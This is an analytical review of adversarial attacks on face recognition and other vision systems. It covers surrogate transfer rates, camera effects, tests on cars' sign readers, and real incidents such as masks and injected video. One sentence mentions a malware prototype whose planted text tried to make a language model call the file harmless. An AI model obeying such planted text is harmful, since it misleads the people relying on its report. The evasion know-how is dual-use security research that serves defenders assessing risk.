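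In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues measured how much leaked information about a face recognition model helps an attacker. For one model, digital dodging attacks succeeded 40% of the time with no inside knowledge, 51% when the attacker had the training images and 93% when the attacker knew the architecture. For another, the three figures were 81%, 78% and 86%, so secrecy had protected it very little. Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps an attacker much more than having the training data. However, they started each of these models from published weights for its architecture, so a surrogate with the right architecture probably shared the target's pretraining as well, which may explain some of the increase to 93%.

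At the other extreme, *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports almost no transfer. The attack made guard models, which screen pictures for unsafe content, flag harmless pictures. It succeeded on 76% to 86% of pictures against the model it was built for, but on only 0.7% to 3.7% against the others. The guard models use different encoders (the components that turn a picture into numbers), and the researchers had tuned the attack to one encoder's internal representation. According to Gupta and colleagues' argument, an attack of this kind should fail on other models.

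A door's software also crops, aligns and resizes the face before passing it to the model, and the surrogate's software may do this differently. In the linear example, if neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, shifting the perturbation by one pixel cuts its agreement with the target from 100% to about 50%, and the attack has no effect. Real perturbations can be less sensitive to such shifts, but an attacker who can't reproduce the preparation steps has to allow for the difference. The attacker also doesn't know the threshold, so can't tell how far to overshoot it.

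Laboratory tests remove most of these unknowns. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, uses a common set-up with 1,000 images of the same size, known labels and published models. In some of its tests, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) keeps every part of the surrogate and target systems identical except the one it is studying. This is a good way to find which part causes transfer, but the resulting transfer rate applies only to an attacker who already has the rest of the target. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), a study of deployed image-moderation services, cites earlier findings that transfer can fall substantially when the data source, architecture and class balance differ, as they normally would for an outsider.

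### What happened on four commercial services

In a 2022 study, Mao and colleagues tested transfer by sending altered images to four leading cloud services whose models they knew almost nothing about. The tasks were to name the object in a photo and to classify a face as male or female, though only three services offered the second. The researchers trained their own surrogate models and tested 180 combinations of architecture, size, training and attack method, with 200 starting images for each task. They limited the perturbation to 0.1 in the L∞ norm, or about 25 of the 256 brightness levels. They could see mild noise in some of the altered images, so they describe the experiment as a stress test.

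The researchers first had to decide what counted as a successful attack. A laboratory classifier gives one label from a fixed list, and the surrogate uses the same list. Each cloud service returned several labels per photo from its own vocabulary, each with a confidence score. For a photo of a baseball, a service might return "sports", "sphere" and "baseball", in that order, and it would be unfair to count that as a mistake.

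Mao and colleagues went through each service's answers to the unaltered photos and listed by hand the labels that were acceptable for each kind of object. They also ignored labels below a minimum confidence, which was 50% for two services and 10% for the other two, because the services scored their answers differently. They then counted two things:

- An image was misclassified if no acceptable label for the real object remained.
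- An image was matched if the service returned a label for the wrong object that the surrogate had named.

A single image can be matched without being misclassified. If a service returns "ball" and "gun" for an altered baseball that the surrogate called a weapon, the image is matched because "gun" fits the surrogate's label, but it is not misclassified because "ball" is still correct. Hand-made lists that are too short make the misclassification rate too high and the matching rate too low, and lists that are too long do the reverse.

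Averaged over the settings, the services misclassified between 6.4% and 23.2% of the altered object photos and had matching rates between 2.9% and 10.0%. The service with the fewest misclassifications had nearly the highest matching rate, 9.7%, so a service that resists one kind of error may not resist the other. For the sex of a face, the services had only two possible answers, so any error was also the one the attacker wanted. They got the sex wrong for between 3% and 12% of the altered images, depending on the service and the sex of the person.

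The matching rate overstates how often an attacker could impersonate a chosen colleague at a door. Most of the attack methods sought any wrong answer, and Mao and colleagues treated whatever label the surrogate then gave as the intended one, whereas an impersonator has to pick the colleague first. The misclassification rate also overstates the attacks' success, because it includes any photos that the service would have got wrong without alteration.

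Mao and colleagues also added random noise at the same limit, without using any gradient, and kept the images that fooled a surrogate. The services misclassified between 16.5% and 39.1% of these images, more than many of the purpose-built attacks achieved. Mao and colleagues conclude that transfer depends much more on the total change, measured by the L2 norm, than on the largest change to any pixel. Some of the errors probably happened because the noise had spoiled the picture. That can easily make a classifier lose the correct label, but there is no reason it would make the picture resemble a particular employee.

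Several rules of thumb from earlier laboratory studies did not hold consistently on the services. The studies had suggested that simpler surrogates produce better attacks, that one family of architectures transfers far better than the rest, and that it helps to widen the surrogate's margin in favour of the wrong answer, on a standard measure. One change in training made the surrogates about 5 percentage points more accurate, but for object photos it lowered the misclassification rate by about 2 points and raised the matching rate by about 2. If the change had made the surrogates more like the targets in general, both rates should have gone up. Mao and colleagues say that training a good surrogate takes trial and error and depends on the task.

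Attacks aiming for a chosen label had a matching rate clearly above zero on every service, so the older finding that such attacks almost never transfer was also too strong. Mao and colleagues add that even an attacker who chose settings at random could expect some success with little effort. They warn against ranking the services by these results, which depend on ten kinds of object and hand-made lists of labels. The companies may also have replaced the models since 2022.

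Some later papers report much higher success rates on commercial services. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) gives 74% to 86% for three attack methods on two services. It used only 50 images, all of which the services had originally classified correctly, so ordinary mistakes were not counted as successes. With a sample that small, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 69% to 91%. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested 60 images on a service that recognises more than 100,000 categories. It counted an attack as successful if the top label was wrong, and also reported a stricter measure that required the correct label to be missing from the top five. With so many categories, a wrong top label may be only slightly off. Neither measure shows whether an attacker could make the service return a particular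 label.

### Why the rates for faces were higher

In *RobFR*, Yang and colleagues attacked two commercial face-comparison services. On one, 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts succeeded. That impersonation rate is far above anything Mao and colleagues found, and impersonation is the error that can let the wrong person through a door. The other service resisted better, but Yang and colleagues still did not call it reliable for security.

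| | Mao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Naming an object | Deciding whether two photos show the same person |
| Largest change per pixel | 0.1 | About 0.03 |
| What the rate describes | Average over many settings | One attack method |
| Any error, or dodging | 6.4% to 23.2% | 76.7% on one service |
| Intended label, or impersonation | 2.9% to 10.0% | 65.0% on the same service |

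The size of the perturbation can't explain the difference, because Yang and colleagues allowed less than a third as much change per pixel. The methods probably explain some of it. Mao and colleagues averaged over good and bad combinations, while Yang and colleagues used a method they had developed for transferring attacks between face models.

The tasks also differ. A face-comparison service gives a single similarity score, so the attacker doesn't have to work with an unknown set of labels or make one label outscore thousands of others. Yang and colleagues' test also gave the impersonator an advantage, because the system compared the altered photo with the same photo of the victim that it had been altered to resemble. An outsider at a door is unlikely to have the employee's enrolment photo, and an attack built on another photo would be less effective.

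The threshold may matter most. Yang and colleagues set it to give the best accuracy on a standard set of 6,000 pairs of photos, half of them showing the same person twice. The service was right on 98.8% of the pairs and wrong on about 72. If half of those errors were false matches, 36 of the 3,000 pairs of strangers matched, and the false match rate was 1.2%, which is 120 times NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000. The test is also too small to set a threshold at that limit, because 3,000 pairs of strangers would produce only 0.3 false matches on average.

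The published models in the same study used such thresholds, which correspond to cosine similarities between 0.16 and 0.46. Templates of unrelated people usually score close to 0, so an impersonator had to raise the score only a little. Two photos of the same person usually score far above the threshold, so dodging required a larger change. With white-box access and the strongest attack, impersonation needed a smaller perturbation than dodging on 14 of the 15 models. Impersonation is usually the harder of the two, and the low thresholds are a likely reason it was easier here. A stricter threshold would make impersonation harder and dodging easier.

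Other studies of faces report mixed results. Tong and colleagues used a stricter threshold, with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and attacked two published models without inside knowledge. Digital dodging succeeded in 26% of cases on one and 55% on the other, with the same limit on changes to each pixel as in *RobFR*. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) found that both its own attack and a classical one succeeded less often when adversarial faces were moved from one face recognition model to another. It also dismisses training a surrogate to imitate a commercial face service, because this would take an impractical number of queries.

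*Breaking High Confidence* (2026) points out that earlier face recognition studies mostly used medium-security thresholds, and that their results don't carry over directly to high-security systems. Its own impersonation attack shows that a strict threshold isn't enough by itself. With 100 queries per identity, the attack succeeded in more than 92% of cases on a commercial service at a threshold recommended for law enforcement. But it wasn't a pure transfer attack, because it relied on similarity scores returned by the service, which a door doesn't normally reveal.

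### From an average to a single attempt

The average transfer rate over many images is a poor guide to whether the one image an attacker brings to a door will work. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would transfer to an unseen model. This uncertainty matters more at a door than online, where an attacker can send a hundred images and keep whichever works.

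A low average success rate can also hide a serious weakness. Mamede and colleagues calculated the success rate for an attacker with many surrogates, counting an image as a success if any surrogate produced a version that worked. They excluded surrogates that shared the target's architecture or had been trained on all of its training images. The rate was still 64%, compared with averages of 7% and 20% for a single surrogate.

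That figure is an upper bound, because it assumes the attacker knows which version will work. The test allowed 60 or 80 versions of each image, depending on the target. If each of 60 versions had an independent 5% chance, at least one would work for 95% of images. The measured rate was well below that, which suggests that some images resist repeated attempts. The result gives testers good reason to try several surrogates before concluding that a system is safe. The single-surrogate averages are probably a better guide to the chances of an intruder who can make only a few attempts, at least if the door's model is no more closely related to the surrogate than these detectors were to each other.

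There is still little evidence about whether attacks transfer to real face recognition products, even in papers whose titles suggest otherwise. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested a patch worn on the face by ten people. They state that they checked transfer only between two academic models and that the patch's effect on commercial systems is an open question. They add that human observers would probably notice the patch.

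## Does the attack survive the camera and the rest of the system?

Researchers measured most of the transfer rates above by sending image files straight to a model. An intruder in front of a door camera has less control over what the model receives. He has to put the perturbation on something he can wear or hold, the camera has to record enough of it, and the rest of the system has to accept the result.

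### What the camera does to a perturbation

Wang and colleagues describe two lossy conversions in their survey of physical attacks on face recognition. First the attacker turns a digital pattern into an object, and the printer and material alter the pattern. Then the camera turns the object back into pixels, and the result depends on the camera's resolution, the light, the angle and the distance.

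The linear classifier from earlier shows why the camera weakens fine patterns most. Changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 moved its score by 1. A slightly out-of-focus lens might make each recorded pixel the average of a 3-by-3 block. If neighbouring changes have unrelated signs, each pixel keeps a ninth of its own change and the contributions of its eight neighbours mostly cancel out, so the score moves by only about 0.11. To raise the score by the required 0.4, the attacker would have to change each pixel by 0.036, or about nine brightness levels, instead of the one level that would be enough with a sharp lens.

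A coarser pattern survives blur better because neighbouring changes have the same sign. But it can't follow the model's weights pixel by pixel, so each change has to be larger, which makes the perturbation easier to see.

Distance has much the same effect as blur, since a face further away covers fewer pixels and each pixel averages over more of the pattern. Turning the head shifts and squeezes the pattern. The camera's software then removes noise and often compresses the image, which tends to discard faint detail. An even change in brightness does less harm to the attack because it leaves the pattern in proportion to the rest of the picture.

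In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered photos on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and ran those photos through the same model they had used to make the changes. They then counted how many of the images that had originally fooled the model no longer did.

| How the researchers made the change | Attacks lost, limit of 16 brightness levels | Attacks lost, limit of 2 levels |
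|---|---|---|
| One step | 12.5% | 61.1% |
| Several small steps | 40.4% | 71.7% |
| Several small steps towards a chosen label | 72.2% | 82.1% |

Small changes and changes closely fitted to the model were the most fragile. The attack in the last row is the closest to impersonation, and its survival rate probably overstates the attacker's success. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as failed only if the model returned to the correct label, so some of the 28% that survived may have produced a wrong label other than the one the attacker chose.

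An image that fooled the model on a computer did not always fool it once photographed, even if it had first done so with high confidence. When the researchers kept only high-confidence images, the share that stopped working after being photographed rose from 40% to 60% for the second method at the larger limit. They suggest that the method reached high confidence through subtle adjustments that a photograph destroys.

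The test conditions were fairly gentle, with normal indoor light, a camera pointing almost straight at the page and printed markers that allowed exact cropping. Many attacks survived them. With the one-step method at the larger limit, the model mislabelled 64% of the photographed adversarial images, compared with 20% of the photographed originals.

A camera's processing can destroy an adversarial perturbation, but it can also amplify or even create one, as Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) showed in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*. They built an attack that fooled a classifier 92% of the time through one camera's processing but had no effect on the same classifier behind other cameras. A test with one camera may therefore be weak evidence about the same model behind another.

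### How much is lost at the distance of a door?

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) found that changing the distance to the camera severely disrupted most attacks. The title's claim was too strong. Researchers responded by computing patterns that work on average over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. This makes attacks more reliable, but as *AdvScene* (2026) points out, the pattern is fixed once printed, and its effect still depends on how the camera sees it.

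An attack's success rate can drop only moderately between simulation and physical tests. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% for camouflage on a 1:18 scale-model vehicle, photographed from various angles and distances. The paper attributes the drop from its simulated results mainly to simulated scenes that did not match the real ones.

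Distance and angle also favour an attacker at a door more than one on a road. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patches designed to hide people from a detector. The patches lost effect as the camera moved back to 9 metres and as the light grew stronger. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), patches worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and from straight ahead. People using a door camera normally stand close to it and face it, often in steady indoor light. The success rates don't apply directly to access control, because these patches hid people instead of making them match somebody else. Even so, a door owner shouldn't count on distance and angle to stop an attack.

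### Can an attack stay invisible at a staffed entrance?

A perturbation has to be large enough for the camera to record. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) made this point about road signs and added that an attacker can't alter the background. Most physical attacks therefore make a large change to a small area, such as a pair of glasses or a patch. Infrared light is a partial exception because some cameras record it and people can't see it, but Wang and colleagues say environmental conditions often limit how well it works.

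Attacks that look normal tend to succeed less often. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which imitated natural damage to traffic signs, found that stronger changes fooled models more often but made the sign look less like the original. Many researchers put little emphasis on appearance. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks and found that only 20 were claimed to look natural to people.

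A visible change need not look suspicious, though. For *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people judged online whether images looked natural. They said yes for 19% of images with ordinary adversarial patches, 81% of those with patches disguised in natural styles, and 77% of those with small digital perturbations. A large change in a plausible style therefore looked about as natural as one that people hardly notice.

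At a staffed entrance, then, the textbook attack with tiny pixel changes is mostly irrelevant unless somebody replaces the camera's data, in which case the guard would see nothing odd on the person's face. An attack that someone wears depends on whether the guard would challenge the wearer. The online study can't settle this, because its participants looked at single pictures and weren't responsible for a building, while a guard sees the object from several sides and can ask the wearer to take it off. But a guard may also be busy, or used to seeing scarves in winter.

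### Three published attacks on four cars

The best measurement of a physical attack on commercial products concerns traffic signs. Many new cars have a camera that reads signs and shows them to the driver. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether published attacks could hide signs from four such cars. They are a different team from the one that wrote the face recognition survey.

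The researchers chose the three published hiding attacks that had already fooled unseen models in the physical world. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. The rebuilt attacks succeeded 61%, 85% and 99% of the time on the models used to create them, compared with 64%, 61% and 99% in the original papers. Poor reproduction is therefore unlikely to explain the later results.

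The researchers generated each of three attacks using two surrogate models and printed the results as stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, so there were five functions to attack and 30 combinations in all. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times on the roof of a car park, in sunshine of similar strength. The cars recognised every unaltered sign.

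The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked all three times in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% against unseen models in the original papers.

Both successes were against one car's stop-sign function, and no attack affected its reading of speed limits. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations, while the attack with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes. At least in this test, published rates did not even predict which attack would do better.

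The average of 6.67% doesn't describe any of the products well, because four functions resisted every combination tested and one failed against a third of them. Wang and colleagues reported the results to the manufacturers but did not publicly identify the vulnerable car.

Three runs per combination is also very few. An attack that worked 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row about once in 20 tests, so "100%" for one combination is uncertain. The overall pattern is more convincing, because none of the 30 combinations gave a mixed result.

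The team estimates that its results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the researchers tested one model from each of four brands and concealed which four.

### One look can be enough

Wang and colleagues think a memory feature, which they call spatial memorization, is part of the explanation. To find it, they displayed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

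This makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it. Making a car see a sign that doesn't exist becomes easier, because one success is enough. If $p_j$ is the chance of success at moment $j$ and the moments are independent, the chances over the whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_j p_j \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_j (1 - p_j)$$

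An attack that hides a sign with probability 0.9 at each of 10 moments has only a $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, chance of hiding it at all 10. A paper that averaged over the moments would report 90%. A false sign that fools the car with probability 0.1 at each of 10 moments has a 65% chance of fooling it at least once.

Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of published attacks in this way. With white-box access, one attack hid a stop sign in nearly every frame taken from beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames taken from between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate was 57%, and its estimated success rate over the whole approach was 6.6%. For attacks on unseen models, the average fell from 39% to about 13%. The version of one attack that makes a sign appear reached 64% on unseen models, compared with 12% for the version that hides a sign.

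But the memory feature can't be the whole explanation. The one car without it also resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car that failed had it. Wang and colleagues call memory "one potential major factor" and say they can't determine the other causes without access to the cars' software.

The slow driving may also have lowered the attack's success rate. For safety the team drove at 5 mph, which keeps a sign 50 metres away in view for about 22 seconds, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign and the attack works with probability 0.9 in each second, the formula gives 9% success at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. Real drivers might therefore be somewhat more exposed than the test suggests. But if success had varied this much by chance from second to second, some combinations should have worked in one or two of three attempts,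 and none did.

Other work on driving also finds that fooling a component does not always affect the whole vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes an earlier study in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70% of objects but had no effect on the complete driving system. It also describes another in which patches on the road surface made cars leave their lane before a driver could react.

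### RAND's doubts about hiding a jeep

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, were sceptical that an enemy could hide a vehicle from AI that searches aerial video for the US Department of Defense.

Researchers attached printed patches to a jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights up to 400 feet. They had white-box access to the three detection models. When they added the patches digitally, detection fell to nearly zero on all three. On the real jeep, the patches could still cause errors at lower heights, such as detecting one jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet they stopped working, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

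Zhang and colleagues calculate that even a patch with 99% success would fail every 3.3 seconds in 30-frame-per-second video, often enough for software to follow the vehicle. They state in a note that this assumes errors in different frames are unrelated. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The vehicle could therefore stay hidden for longer than 3.3 seconds at a time, and also stay visible for longer when the patch fails.

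In a separate digital test, Zhang and colleagues varied how much the attacker knew about a small image classifier. An attacker with full knowledge cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one who knew neither the training data nor the architecture still cut it to 18%. Missing knowledge therefore weakened this attack only a little, while physical conditions greatly weakened the attack in the jeep test, even with full knowledge. The two tests used different tasks, though, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the small classifier's results may not carry over to other systems.

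They found something similar with sound. A sophisticated attack on speech recognition stopped working when they played it through the air, and cruder changes to a recording confused a speaker-identification system more. They reproduced many published attacks but not all, and suspected that researchers had cherry-picked some of the examples.

The jeep experiment is good evidence that a pattern has to be large enough for the camera to resolve, but it gives no reliable success rate for other systems. None of the models had a category for jeeps, two weren't designed for desert scenes, and one often classified the unpatched jeep as a building.

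### What carries over to a door

These studies suggest that door owners can learn little about a particular product from a published success rate, and that the way a system combines several images can matter as much as the model. The 6.67% figure isn't a reliable estimate for doors, because a car approaches a sign from far away in changing light, whereas a visitor stands still near the camera. Sign readers also have no liveness detection, and a hiding attack doesn't need to produce any particular answer.

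The most important factor is whether the attack hides something or makes something false appear. Both studies tested attacks that hide something, which corresponds to dodging. RAND explicitly left false detections for later work. Impersonation is closer to making a false sign appear, because the system only has to accept the intruder once for the door to open. The rule that protected the cars could therefore help an intruder.

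Suppose a door camera takes 10 pictures of each visitor, and an impersonator has a 0.1 probability of matching in each. If any single match opens the door, he gets in 65% of the time. If the system requires at least six matches, his chance falls to about 1 in 7,000, while an employee who matches in 90% of pictures still gets in 99.8% of the time. These figures assume that the pictures are independent, but pictures taken within a second or two are far from it. The stricter rule would therefore help less in practice, and someone would have to measure how much on the actual system.

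### From one stage to the whole system, and from one try to many

As in the earlier example of a disguise that got in 5% of the time, the chances at each stage multiply. Suppose that the camera records an intruder's disguise well enough in 30% of tries, the model then accepts the match in 50% of those, and liveness detection passes 20% of the accepted ones. His chance of getting through is

$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.03$$

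or 3%. Separate tests of each stage can't establish this figure. If 15% of tries produce a match and 20% of all tries pass liveness detection, the share that does both could be anything from 0 to 15%. It is 3% if the two are unrelated, but they may well be related. In laboratory tests on open-source models, *Ghost Attack* (2026) found that recognition and liveness checks could fail together, at varying rates.

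A 3% chance sounds small, but if tries were independent it would grow to about 9% over three tries and 46% over twenty.

Real attempts are not independent, since a disguise that has failed once will probably fail again. Small things such as the intruder's position or the light change between attempts, but the all-or-nothing results with the cars suggest that they sometimes make little difference. The same 3% average can therefore correspond to very different risks.

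| What lies behind the 3% average | 1 try | 3 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every try has an independent 3% chance | 3% | 9% | 46% |
| One disguise in 10 suits the door, and then works in 30% of tries | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Three disguises in 100 suit the door, and then always work | 3% | 3% | 3% |

In the last case, a limit on attempts doesn't stop an intruder with a single disguise, since he either gets in at once or never does. But if he brings a new disguise each time, or tries to match a different employee, his attempts become more independent and his chances move towards those in the first row. He may also learn from his failures, which isn't accounted for in the table. An owner rarely knows which row applies, so limiting attempts is still sensible. A limit of three causes employees little trouble if the system rejects them only occasionally, though someone whose new beard caused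 the first rejection may well fail all three times and need another way in.

At a door where visitors first present a card, the system can limit the number of failed attempts for each card. At a one-to-many door, a failed attempt isn't linked to any employee, so a limit for each employee wouldn't stop a stranger. The system would have to count failures at the reader, and an intruder could then lock everyone out by failing on purpose.

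People can limit attempts too. Suppose that each independent try has a 3% chance of success, and that a guard or an alarm catches the intruder after 10% of failed tries. Even if the system let him continue indefinitely, he would get in before being caught only about 24% of the time:

$$\frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.1} \approx 0.24$$

Without that risk, he would almost certainly get in eventually. Somebody has to notice the failures for this to work.

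## What attackers have done to face recognition systems

Criminals have beaten face recognition systems with stolen photos, wigs, masks and video. In the best-documented cases, the attackers are not known to have used perturbations calculated to make a model err. Such perturbations have worked in laboratories and in authorised exercises, where testers attack a real system with permission. A crime shows that an attack worked on a real system and that somebody thought it worth the risk. An authorised exercise shows that an attack is possible, but not that criminals use it. A laboratory demonstration shows what an attack can do under conditions the researchers chose.

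MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, publishes *ATLAS* (2020), a knowledge base of attacks on AI. The July 2026 edition labels 18 of its 68 case studies as real incidents and the other 50 as exercises. An incident need not be a crime. In one, an outside researcher got into a face recognition company's source code through a misconfigured server and found login credentials and keys to 70,000 stored video samples.

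### The tax fraud in Shanghai

In an information sheet, MITRE (2023) cites "losses of over $77 million" from an adversarial attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system. The case is a fraud that two people had run in Shanghai since 2018. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, they used a shell company to issue fake tax invoices, which prosecutors valued at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million).

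That figure is the face value of the invoices, and no one has shown that this much money was stolen. The newspaper says the group made "millions of yuan", which suggests a much smaller profit. The tax authority's loss would depend on how the group's clients used the invoices.

The attackers used an injection attack, sending the system a video made in advance from stolen photographs instead of live data from a phone's camera. The face in the video was the victim's, so the recognition model correctly reported a match. The system failed by accepting the video as a live person and evidently not confirming that the data came from the camera.

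The attack can be called adversarial in a broad sense, since the fraudsters altered photos to deceive a check. But they had no reason to keep the changes small, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they used a surrogate model or gradients. The case therefore doesn't test whether imperceptible perturbations work on a deployed face recognition model.

The tax fraud is an imperfect guide to attacks on doors, because the fraudsters controlled the phone that was supposed to film them. A door reader belongs to the building's owner, so an intruder would have to tamper with the reader or its connection, possibly in view of a guard. A door that opens after an employee verifies their face on their own phone is much closer to the tax system.

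### Wigs and printed masks

MITRE also records a man who filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California from October 2020 to December 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. An identity-verification service compared his selfies with the photos on forged driving licences, which carried other people's names but his own face. He wore the same wig in both pictures. A court later sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

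The face comparison was correct here too, because both pictures showed the same man. The service mistakenly accepted the forged licences. The equivalent weak point at a door is enrolment. Somebody who enrols their own face under an employee's name will pass every later comparison, even if the model resists adversarial examples.

A case from Wenzhou, China, is closer to access control. The OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025) describes local government employees who wore printed masks of colleagues' faces to clock in for absent staff. This was a presentation attack, and also impersonation in the strict sense, because the system accepted the wearers as particular colleagues. It did so even though the masks must have been fairly conspicuous, since surveillance cameras recorded them.

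The OECD's account is a short AI-generated summary that gives no success rate, so it shows only that the method worked on this system. The absent colleagues may also have helped by supplying good photographs, which an outsider would have to find. Still, the case shows that an insider may need little technical skill when nobody is watching the camera.

### What authorised exercises have shown

The best evidence that adversarial examples can fool a commercial face recognition product comes from a 2020 test by MITRE's AI red team, a group of testers who play the part of attackers. The team carried out a physical attack on a commercial face identification service, trying to cause a targeted error, meaning one particular wrong answer. MITRE records that the attack succeeded.

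This shows that such attacks can work on a commercial product, but not how often, because MITRE gives no success rate. The team had advantages that an intruder at a door normally lacks, including a valid account and access to the service's programming interface. MITRE's summary doesn't mention liveness detection, and the service may well have replaced its model since 2020.

Microsoft's testers similarly combined methods in a 2020 exercise against one of the company's internal services, using a valid account and extracting data as well as making adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that exercises of this kind often exploit security gaps unrelated to machine learning. An intruder who steals a model through an ordinary network flaw has white-box access to it and no longer depends on transfer, so network security is also a defence against adversarial examples.

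In November 2025 MITRE added an exercise by the red team of iProov, a company that sells face verification. The testers replaced a mobile device's camera data with face-swapped images and got past both the face recognition and the liveness detection, including checks that ask the user to move. The news site SecurityBrief explains that deepfake tools can now reproduce the facial movement such checks require, and that replacing the camera's data removes some protections that rely on trusted hardware. It also quotes iProov's chief scientific officer, whose company sells protection against such attacks, on an "explosion" in ways to attack identity checks.

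Like the Shanghai fraud, this was an injection attack with a false face, not a test of small perturbations. In principle, an attacker who controls the camera's data could add a perturbation with exact pixel values and avoid the distortion that printing and photographing cause. He would have little reason to do so if a convincing video of the victim already produces a match.

### A laboratory test with make-up

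Laboratory studies can include comparisons that crimes never provide. In a study at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, 20 participants walked through a hallway filmed by two cameras, and the face recognition system was supposed to flag them as blacklisted. Make-up chosen with the help of an algorithm had a success rate of 98%, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers use makeup to elude facial recognition via novel black-box attack*. The researchers also tried ordinary make-up, which did not fool the models, according to Communications of the ACM.

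That comparison suggests that the attack succeeded because of the calculated pattern, not just because people wore make-up. But the attack was dodging, which wouldn't open an office door. The researchers also ran the test themselves in a hallway, so the 98% figure can't be applied to a commercial product.

### Has anyone recorded a crime with adversarial examples?

In 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues looked through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

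In September 2025 MITRE added one incident to ATLAS under that name, in which phishing pages with altered logos got past the part of a commercial detector that looks for imitated brands. These are the crudely altered pages that Apruzzese and colleagues studied in 2022, so the incident isn't new. MITRE says other parts of the detector still flagged the pages, so the attack failed against the system as a whole.

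None of the 18 incidents in ATLAS is a crime that used a calculated perturbation against face recognition. Criminals do try to mislead models in other ways. In June 2025 researchers found a malware prototype containing text that seemed intended to make a language model report the file as harmless. The text didn't work on the models they tested.

The AI Incident Database is harder to check by category. In *GMF*, its classification of technical causes, the most common known cause is generalisation failure, where a model does badly on inputs unlike those it learned from, with 68 incidents. Attacks with adversarial inputs are not among the top five known causes, but the fifth has 36 incidents, so there could be a couple of dozen such attacks in the database without their making the list. Another of the database's breakdowns puts 76 of nearly 1,000 incidents under privacy and security. The entries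 in its *Facial recognition systems* also include disputes over the technology's use, such as reports that New Orleans police received real-time alerts despite a local ordinance.

These figures contain no evidence of a crime of this kind since 2022, but they don't rule out a few. Counting entries by label can also produce false positives. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, files the Shanghai fraud under "Adversarial Example", although the recognition model made no mistake in that attack.

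The way these collections get their reports is a bigger problem. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) compared nine of them in *Position*. Most depended on public sources such as research papers and news stories, three accepted direct submissions, and only one, with 32 incidents, used anonymous reports. MIT, which runs its own analysis of the AI Incident Database, warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample. Bieringer and colleagues write that AI security incidents "seem not to occur widely", but they want a standard way to report them, partly because existing records leave out details needed for analysis.

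### What 139 practitioners had seen

An anonymous survey can uncover attacks that companies never make public. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems or workflows. This survey came before the one that asked 271 practitioners about outsiders' access. Twenty-four (17.3%) of the 139 said yes, and the researchers sorted their descriptions by type.

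| What the practitioners described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion, meaning inputs that make a model err | 3 |
| Poisoning, meaning interference with training data | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other attacks not aimed at machine learning | 4 |
| Descriptions missing or too vague to classify | 9 |

None of the three evasion cases in the survey concerned face recognition. In one, which did not involve images, job seekers adapted their applications to a recruitment system. The other two were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The recruitment case may therefore be the only deliberate evasion attack in the survey.

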